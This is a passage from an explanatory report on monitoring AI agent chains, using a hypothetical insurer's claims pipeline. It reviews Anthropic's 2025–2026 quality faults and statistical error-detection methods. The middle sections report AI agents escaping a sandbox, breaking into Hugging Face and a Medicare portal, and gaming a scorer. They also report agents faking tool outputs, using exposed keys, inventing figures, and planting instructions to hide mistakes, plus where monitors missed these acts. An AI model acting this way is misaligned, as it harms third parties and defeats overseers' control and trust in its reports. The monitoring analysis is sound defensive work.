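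| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes lost the most probable token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of traffic across servers, increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The insurer's small and large regions had these same shares, and the smaller fault there was barely visible in the daily total.

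The fault affected many more users than these percentages suggest. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too.

Agents are particularly exposed to misrouting because they make many requests per task. If the insurer's assessment agent sent 20 requests per claim, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about 15% of claims would include at least one misrouted request. If the chance were 16% per request, 97% of claims would. With sticky routing, the fault would affect fewer claims, but each of those would get several bad responses.

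The insurer's traces would probably not have revealed the cause. They can record which model answered, but the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4. An operator that rents a model usually cannot see which server handled a request, so it cannot chart the affected servers separately.

The history of the compiler fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed what they believed was a proper repair. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which could return completely wrong results for certain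 batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

### What the token faults imply for confidence scores

Anthropic's account does not cover confidence scores, so what follows about them is inferred from how the software works. The second fault gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A confidence score calculated from those same probabilities could have looked normal even with a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. The score might have dipped a few words later, because the model was then continuing a text with a stray word in it, but it is hard to guess how far.

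With the compiler fault, the confidence score would have depended on where in the software the operator got the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "covered" a probability of 0.90, "excluded" 0.06 and "unclear" 0.04, and the software mistakenly drops "covered". It then rescales the other two to add up to 1, which raises "excluded" to 0.60. If the agent writes "excluded", a score taken before the rescaling is 0.06, a clear warning, but one taken afterwards is 0.60, which could pass for an ordinary close decision.

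A confidence score that the agent states in its answer is no more reliable, because the same faulty software produces it. A separate model, as in Zhao and colleagues' proxy method, would be more likely to detect a stray word if it ran on other hardware, because it calculates its own probabilities for the finished text. The insurer doesn't need a confidence score to detect foreign characters, since an ordinary program can count the letters to English-speaking customers that contain Thai script. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, though these would not catch the other two faults.

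### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the new software on a small group. These checks missed the problems that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if a coding agent writes a line with a syntax error, it can read the error message and repair the line, and an evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success. The number of steps and failed tool calls would probably have risen in such runs, so a chart of either might have been more sensitive than the evaluation.

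Anthropic also concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the faults harder to diagnose. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and affected fewer than one in 250,000 on Google's. The other two faults did not occur on either platform. A customer who reached Claude through Google could therefore report no problems while another who used Anthropic's own service got corrupted code.

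Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. The insurer could have a similar problem if its rules keep medical or financial details out of the traces.

Users first reported degraded answers in early August, at about the time the misrouting began, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Plotting deployments next to anomalies, as AWS advises, would have helped, provided the chart included routine changes to traffic as well as new models and prompts.

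Customers waited longer for an explanation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, gave dates on 9 September for two faults that the company considered resolved, 35 days after the first fault began. On 12 September Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. An insurer that noticed its agents getting worse in August would have had good reason to spend the weeks before these notices looking for the fault in its own instructions and data.

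Anthropic planned better debugging tools and continuous quality evaluations on its production systems. It also asked users to keep sending feedback, because their reports of specific changes had helped it isolate the faults.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second period affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which most companies use to access the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes the company made deliberately.

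On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

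On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn instead of happening once, so Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

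On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

A 3% drop is easy to miss. An agent that normally solves 400 of an evaluation's 500 tasks would solve 388 after the drop. If task results were independent, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 13 tasks through chance, so one run before the change and one after would not be enough to tell whether the agent had got worse. But if the insurer's correct decisions fell by 3%, it would make about 58 more wrong decisions every day.

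The length limit could also have raised any confidence score that multiplies token probabilities, because such scores are usually higher for shorter answers. This is an inference; Anthropic does not report it. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 200-token answer scores 0.13 and a 100-token answer scores 0.37. In that case, an operator charting the score would have seen it almost triple while the quality of the work fell.

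### Resource use and user reports as signals

The reasoning bug had a detectable effect on resource use. Providers keep the processed beginning of a conversation in a cache so that they don't have to process it again at every turn. The bug deleted reasoning from the conversation, which changed its beginning and caused cache misses. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits faster than expected.

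Cost can be a very sensitive signal in such a case. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, a fall in the share of cached tokens from 90% to 60% multiplies the average cost per token by about 2.4. The cost alert that the CNCF's engineers recommend would probably have fired on many of the affected sessions.

The same alert would have missed the other two changes. Lower effort made the agent faster and reduced its token use, and the length limit was meant to shorten its output. Both would have looked like improvements on a chart of cost or response time. The insurer should investigate an unexplained fall in cost as well as a rise, since the agent may be doing fewer checks.

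InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, although the symptoms match. The insurer could track a similar measure, such as how many policy clauses the assessment agent opens before it decides. It could do this without checking outcomes, but somebody would still have to find out whether a fall meant carelessness or simpler insurance claims.

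Neither Anthropic's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the reasoning bug in most of the versions staff used, and the bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Finding and confirming the cause took Anthropic more than a week. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by submitting feedback or posting specific examples online.

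That is a problem for a chain of agents, which has no user in the middle. A programmer who sees Claude Code lose track of its task can complain within minutes. When the insurer's lookup agent develops the same fault, the assessment agent takes its record and continues. One user whom InfoQ quotes said that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed until it surfaces "3 tasks downstream". The insurer's closest substitutes for users are the employees who handle appeals and review doubtful claims. They could have a button for reporting odd decisions that attaches the agent version and data file to each report.

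### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Claude's answers got worse in its incidents, while in OpenAI's 2026 incidents agents took unauthorised actions, often competently. In July, agents in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, lists the events and the warnings that preceded them.

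| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through an internal server for software packages | At about this time, a team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on that server | On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
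| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert on 5 July | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert that led OpenAI to the break-in | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights on an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert on unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

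Hugging Face detected the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring uses a language model to separate important security signals from routine noise, and a combination of such signals exposed the intruder. Hugging Face published the notice within five days of the first intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies exchanged findings.

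One of OpenAI's early warnings was an ordinary technical failure, when the overloaded package server went down a week before the break-in. Requests to the server must have failed, so a chart of technical errors would very probably have shown a jump on 4 July. Of these incidents, this is the strongest case for using error rates as an early warning. But the failure was a side effect of heavy traffic, and it came eight days after the agents had gained administrator rights. The staff who responded repaired the server and removed the access they had found, but the agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

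OpenAI's alerts therefore worked several times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. In June, the on-call staff treated network scanning as part of a hacking test, which was understandable because the agents had been asked to hack. An alert about a behaviour is hard to interpret when the permitted task produces similar behaviour.

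### Agents that succeeded by cheating

The test asked agents to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done, and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

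In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they found a general way to obtain the flags without solving the tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the correct flag but believed they also had to show that they had found it properly, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check. Many agents therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, trying to raise a score that they could not improve.

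A chart of task errors would probably have shown fewer errors than usual. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If agents appeared to solve even half of the 198 by cheating, the success rate would rise by 11 percentage points. An alert that fires only when errors rise would miss this, but one that also fires on a sudden improvement would at least have prompted somebody to ask how the agents were solving tasks that no earlier model had solved.

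Confidence scores would have been hard to interpret. An agent with the right flag might have reported high confidence that its answer was correct, or low confidence that the scorer would accept it. Neither score would have measured whether the agent was allowed to do what it did. Some agents raised that question in their written reasoning, which a confidence score for the answer would not have captured. OpenAI quotes one that called an attack on a third party "arguably unauthorized", and a few agents refused to take part.

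The traces were not always reliable. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately produced false tool outputs in more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or over 7%. These false outputs were easily recognisable tests, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts. Still, an operator should compare an agent's trace with a log the agent cannot write to, such as one kept by the database it queried.

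The independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm OpenAI's own report, so the dates of the alerts and the staff's reactions rest on the company's account. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The insurer's agents would presumably be much less likely to behave this way, but if one did, the insurer's charts would have the same blind spot.

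### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given another agent an ordinary research task, to find information on medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

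The published chronology lists no alert for that day. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past agent runs. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* dates the action to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August. Time zones explain the first difference and may explain the second. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI found the activity while looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its models were not supposed to take.

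OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

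The agency's own monitoring seems never to have detected the intrusion. The portal's software may have accepted the agent's requests as valid, so the technical error rate could have stayed flat on both the portal's side and the agent's. The failed attempts at the health institute probably caused some technical errors, but a few refusals are easy to miss among the dead links and blocked pages that a research agent encounters every day.

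### Why a completed action need not count as an error

If the insurer's lookup agent requests a file it isn't allowed to read and the server refuses, the log records a technical error. If the agent instead finds a colleague's password and uses it, the server returns the right policy and logs a success. The customer may even get the correct decision. The technical error rate can then fall, because the server no longer refuses the agent's requests.

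Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one harmless-looking case, an unreleased model had to name lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the correct answer with its own program, then uploaded its file to the internet and cited that without telling the user. There was no technical error, and a downstream agent that checked the citation would have found a page that agreed with the answer, because the upstream agent had written both.

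In another case, a model used an exposed access key without permission to look for earnings figures from a Californian county. It didn't get them, so it made figures up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use. This is upstream corruption, because the next agent would have received the invented figures as a complete result, even though the failed retrieval may have left a technical error in the log. An operator could catch some of these cases by flagging any run in which a required source returned nothing but the answer still cites it.

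Two of the other disclosed cases involved summaries that models wrote of their own work. In the first, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions. In the second, several instances of a model added instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. Summaries are often used to hand off a task, and the agent that continues it may read nothing else. If the insurer's intake agent added "do not mention the missing invoice" to its claim record, the format would still be valid and the assessment agent might obey. The insurer could reject any free text in the record that looks like an instruction.

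For detecting unauthorised actions, it is more useful to compare what an agent did with what it was allowed to do. The insurer can list which tables each agent may read and which addresses it may contact, and raise an alert on any other attempt, whether or not it succeeds. This check needs no baseline or confidence score, but it misses misuse of a permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong person.

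### The monitoring that OpenAI added

Before the incident, OpenAI already used programs called chain-of-thought monitors to read models' written reasoning. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI later applied such monitors to a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the computing environment had both become more frequent as training went on. Nobody was watching a chart of how often these behaviours occurred at the time, but one would have shown the increase.

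OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitors examine reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

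OpenAI is also adding sensors on its computers, shared monitoring of networks and access rights across research systems, and tripwires (decoys that no legitimate program should touch). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later version with several layers. Probes of the model's activations first look for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the reasoning and tool calls, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript before a person gets involved. None of these layers depends on a fall in confidence or a rise in technical errors.

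When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so the replay cannot show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident.

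A real incident on 20 September was a better test of the monitoring. An agent in a training run reached a public chatbot although it should have had no internet access. According to Mediafax, monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was much faster than the 54 days in the Medicare case. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before anybody stopped it, and in that time the insurer could process about 200 claims.

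OpenAI's review then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, the agent did not get the information it was seeking, and the monitoring therefore classified the attempt to get out as failed, even though the requests had left the isolated environment.

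## Alarms built on a small checked sample

Anthropic's users supplied examples that helped it find its faults, but the insurer's chain has no user in the middle to complain. Its operator can pay people to check a few outputs every day. A person who reads the contract and the invoice can find a wrong decision even if every agent reported high confidence in it. Such checks are expensive; in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a score from an LLM judge. A participant at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how human annotation should interact with a model used as a judge. One answer is to have the judge score every output and use the human checks to measure the judge's error.

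### Correcting a judge with 200 human checks

Suppose the insurer's agents handle 20,000 claims in ten days, and a judge marks 5% of the decisions as wrong. Staff also check 200 randomly chosen claims, 20 a day, and find 16 errors. The judge flags 10 of those 16 and none of the other 184. On the checked claims, the error rate is 8% and the judge's figure is 5%, which is 3 percentage points too low. Adding those 3 points to the judge's 5% for all claims gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

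The staff's own figure is also 8%, but using the judge corrects for an unlucky sample. If the 200 claims happened to include 20 errors, of which the judge flagged 14, the human checks alone would give 10%. The corrected estimate would still be 5% + (10% − 7%) = 8%, because the judge flagged 7% of this sample and 5% overall, a sign that the sample was worse than average.

The general formula is

estimated error rate = *w* × *J*(unchecked) + *H*(checked) − *w* × *J*(checked),

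where *H* is the error rate that people find, *J* is the rate that the judge finds, and *w* is the weight given to the judge, which is 1 in this example. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference. If the checked sample is random, the estimate is right on average even with a bad judge, because the judge's bias appears in both *J* terms and cancels out.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. With *n* checked and *N* unchecked outputs, the variance of the estimate is

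(*p*(1 − *p*) + *w*²*q*(1 − *q*) − 2*wc*)/*n* + *w*²*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*.

Here *p* is the true error rate, *q* is the share of outputs the judge flags, and *c* is the covariance between the judge's flags and the real errors, which measures how well they match. In the example, *c* is 0.05 − 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.046, and the 95% margin is 2.4 points. With the human checks alone, the margin is 3.8 points, and reaching 2.4 would take about 500 checks.

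A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If only 4 of the judge's 10 flags were real errors, the margin at full weight would be 4.1 points, wider than with no judge. Reducing the weight to a third would narrow it to 3.6 points.

### A lower bound that allows continuous checking

Suppose the insurer's normal error rate is 4% and it tolerates an increase of one percentage point, so its limit is 5%. After ten days, the corrected estimate minus its margin of error is 5.6%, which is high enough to justify an alarm. The same calculation using only the human checks gives 4.2%, which is below the limit.

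This calculation is valid for a single look. If the insurer repeats it every ten days with new claims, and each look has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 60%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the corrected estimate with a bound that remains valid however often the operator looks. The method has four steps:

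1. Use checked outputs from a healthy period to calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate.
2. At each later step, calculate the corrected estimate and average it with those of all earlier steps.
3. Subtract a margin from this running average to get a lower bound.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

As a formula, the alarm fires when

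*r̄*ₜ − *u*(*V*ₜ)/*t* > *U*₀ + ε,

where *r̄*ₜ is the running average after *t* steps, *U*₀ is the upper bound on the normal rate and ε is the tolerance. *V*ₜ adds up the squared differences between each step's estimate and the running average before it, so noisy estimates widen the margin. The function *u* turns this total into a margin that depends on the accepted chance of a false alarm.

A betting example explains why the bound holds under repeated checks. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that errors have become more common. If they haven't, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, so the chance of ever reaching five dollars is at most one in five, no matter how often anybody looks at the balance. The margin comes from the same kind of calculation. A daily limit or a CUSUM eventually gives a false alarm, whereas this rule caps the chance that one ever occurs.

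The method monitors the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a recent increase. If the insurer's error rate is 4% for 300 days and then doubles to 8%, the running average takes another 100 days to pass 5%. Starting a new average every month would shorten this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The question-answering experiment

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answering questions from five benchmarks on subjects such as medicine and common sense. A larger model, the judge, answered the same questions, and the method provisionally counted an error when the two answers differed. Each step had one output with a known right answer and 15 without.

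At step 200, the researchers switched to harder questions, chosen because another model had answered them incorrectly. The true running error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for the checked outputs alone. The combined method's alarm therefore came about 300 steps after the switch. The error rate took 80 of those steps to pass the tolerated level, and the method took about 220 more to gather enough evidence.

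Better judges led to earlier alarms. The table shows the average step at which the alarm fired, both with the judge's weight fixed at 1 and with the weight adjusted using the previous 60 steps.

| Judge | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge barely helped at full weight. The strongest judge, with an adjusted weight, cut the delay between the shift and the alarm from about 330 steps to 250. In separate runs without a shift, fewer than 15% ever raised a false alarm, which met the target.

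A test on an image classifier compared the combined method with an alarm that used no checked outputs during monitoring. As the pictures became noisier, the true running error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the checked outputs alone raised one at about step 800. The alarm without checks never fired. In another version, the classifier's own confidence replaced the judge, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. So confidence can help an alarm even if it could not support one by itself, as long as people keep checking how it relates to errors.

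The insurer would probably gain about as much. For a fault present from the first day, with an error rate of 8%, a limit of 5% and a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the paper's approximate formula gives a delay of about 330 human checks without the judge and 300 with it. At 20 checks a day, that is 17 and 15 days. The judge cuts the variance by 60%, but a corrected estimate from a single check can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the bound has to allow for that wider range. Halving the judge's weight reduces the number of checks to about 275.

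These figures assume that the insurer knows its normal error rate exactly. If it estimates the rate from 1,000 checked claims, the uncertainty raises the limit by about one point. Detecting a doubling of errors then takes about 700 checks (35 days) without the judge, or 520 checks (26 days) with the judge at half weight. By day 26, the agents would have made about 2,000 extra wrong decisions, so an alarm based on 20 checks a day is slow even when errors double.

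### Samples that misrepresent or miss the fault

The correction relies on a random sample. Suppose staff check only claims that customers have disputed. They find 32 errors in 200 claims, and the judge flags 20 of those 32. The correction then adds 6 points instead of 3 and gives an error rate of 11%, although the true rate is still 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that prediction-powered corrections can be biased in this way when the checked outputs differ from the rest.

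That paper recommends an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which for errors becomes

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real errors the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes. In the disputed claims, sensitivity is 20/32, or 62.5%, and specificity is 100%. The formula gives 0.05/0.625 = 8%, which is the correct error rate.

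In a test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, this estimator's bias stayed below 0.007 when the mix of checked outputs changed, while the paper's own calibration method was off by up to 0.14. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only about 1.44. The formula divides by that sum minus 1, so it more than doubled any error in the flagged share. A small checked sample also makes the estimate imprecise. With the original 16 errors, of which the judge flagged 10, the judge's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 82%, which gives an error rate between 6% and 13%.

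The Rogan–Gladen estimator also assumes that the judge catches the same share of errors as before. If the judge reads last year's policies after the faulty import, it may miss all the new errors. The flagged share then stays the same, and so does an estimate that uses last month's sensitivity. The insurer therefore still needs new random checks.

Even a random sample can miss a rare fault. In the small region, the faulty import causes 8 wrong decisions a day among 2,000 claims, so the chance that 200 random checks include none of them is 0.996²⁰⁰, or 45%. The insurer would need about 750 checks, or 37 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can check some regions or unusual claims more often if it weights the results. For example, if it checks one in 10 claims from one region and one in 100 elsewhere, each checked claim counts as 10 claims in that region and 100 elsewhere.

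A single error can still be useful if somebody looks into it. An employee who finds last year's policy attached to a claim has found a likely cause, and the insurer can search the database for other outdated policies the same afternoon. The statistical alarm may take weeks longer to go off, since one more error is well within normal variation.

The most serious failure occurs when the staff who check claims accept the same falsehood as the agents. If they see only the policy that the lookup agent fetched, a payment under last year's terms looks right to them too. They record no error, so the correction adds nothing, and the bound is valid only for the rate of errors that staff can recognise. The insurer should give staff the signed contract or another record that the import could not have changed.

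### Judges that share the system's errors

If the judge makes the same mistakes as the agents, it does less to reduce the margin of error, but it doesn't make the monitoring method's estimate wrong. Suppose the judge runs on the same model as the assessment agent, and flags 1% of all claims but only 2 of the 16 errors that staff find. A chart of the judge's flags alone would show an error rate of 1%. The correction adds the missing 7 points and still gives 8%, but with a margin of 3.5 points instead of 2.4.

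Without human checks, nothing corrects those errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each provider to grade other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. It overstated accuracy most for models from its own provider. The paper recommends calibrating each judge on verified answers for each model it grades, so the insurer should repeat the calibration when either the judge or the model changes.

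Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

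Using different providers or another type of judge may not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. By the same formula, the ten would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a separate kind of model built for such decisions. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes, which again requires people.

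Changing the judge's model or prompt can greatly change its scores. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that such choices could shift the results of machine labelling by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also warn that a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a comparison if its mistakes are systematic. For example, if the insurer's judge makes most of its mistakes on roof claims, a hailstorm that brings in more of those claims will change the agents' measured error rate even if the agents perform as well as before. Regular human checks would correct both problems.

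Reid and colleagues add that a system can adapt to its grader. If the insurer keeps editing the assessment agent's instructions until the judge's score rises, the agent may end up making decisions that score well but don't follow the policy.

### Drift between checked windows

Regular checks can also reveal when a previously reliable agent has changed. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, studied councils of three language models that debate a question by proposing answers and challenging or accepting each other's. A formula then combines their positions, weighting each model based on how often it was right on checked tasks. A model that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

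To find out how soon checks reveal a change, the researchers had two of the three models argue for wrong answers on part of a window of checked tasks. For each right answer, they compared how often each model supported each possible answer with its rates in an earlier, healthy window. If a model used to support "yes" 70% of the time when "yes" was right, and now does so 60% of the time, the difference is 0.1.

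The average difference was 0.036 when the models misbehaved on a tenth of the tasks, 0.074 on a fifth, 0.105 on three tenths and 0.358 on all of them. But two healthy windows differed by 0.033 through chance. An alarm would therefore be clear when the models misbehaved on a fifth of the tasks in a window, but misbehavior on a tenth was indistinguishable from noise. If the insurer checks claims in ten-day windows and a fault starts on the last day, the first window may look normal and only the next one will show the change.

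Weighting models' votes by their results on old checks can work worse than counting every vote equally. When two models in the council behaved well during the checked window and turned hostile only afterwards, the weighted vote was right on 17% of tasks, compared with 37% for a simple majority vote. Recalculating the weights from a window in which a fifth of the tasks were contaminated raised accuracy to 45%.

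A hostile model could not have avoided detection by stating high confidence, because the comparison uses only its positions and the right answers. Labeling is also manageable, since about 25 labels were enough to set the initial weights. However, the experiment used factual questions with a fixed list of answers, so the insurer would first have to reduce its decisions to a similar list, such as "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents".

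### Test claims with known answers

A fixed test set is a collection of tasks with known answers that the operator reruns after every change to a model, prompt or tool. It can catch a new version that makes more mistakes while reporting the same confidence. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in the mix of customers cannot cause a false alarm.

Such a test easily misses a small drop, as Anthropic's evaluations showed, but comparing the two versions' results on each task makes it more sensitive. Suppose the insurer's new version gets 12 fewer of 500 test claims right. If 20 claims changed from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 4% of the time. If 60 changed from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, the same net loss could easily be chance. Running each claim several times reduces these random changes.

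Most of the work comes at the start. If a person needs 15 minutes to establish the right decision on a claim, 500 claims take 125 hours. Each rerun uses as much computing as a quarter of a day's traffic. When the insurer changes its terms, for example by no longer covering phones left in parked cars, somebody has to correct the answers for the affected test claims, or an agent that still follows the old terms will pass. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a recognisable test.

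The same test claims can show how the chain handles an upstream fault. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults, such as corrupted outputs, contradictory results and delays, where agents hand over work or use memory and tools. The operator then measures whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For example, the insurer could replace the policy with last year's version in 100 test claims. If 80 decisions come out wrong, the insurer can directly estimate how many such errors get through, which it could not do from confidence scores. The test should run in a separate environment so that no customer receives a wrong letter.

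But a test set with its own stored policies doesn't use the live database, so it would miss the faulty import. To catch the error, the insurer has to insert claims with known answers into live traffic, where they go through the same agents, tools and records as real claims. It then learns the same day whether the agents answered correctly, whatever confidence they report.

Test claims catch more faults when they cover several policies in each region. If the import corrupts half the policies in a region and the insurer always tests the same one, it has a 50% chance of never noticing. With five different policies, the chance of catching the fault on the first day is 97%. Covering 100 regions this way takes 500 test claims a day, which adds 25% to the agents' work. Testing the five policies in turn, one per day, reduces the extra work to 5%, but detection can then take up to five days.

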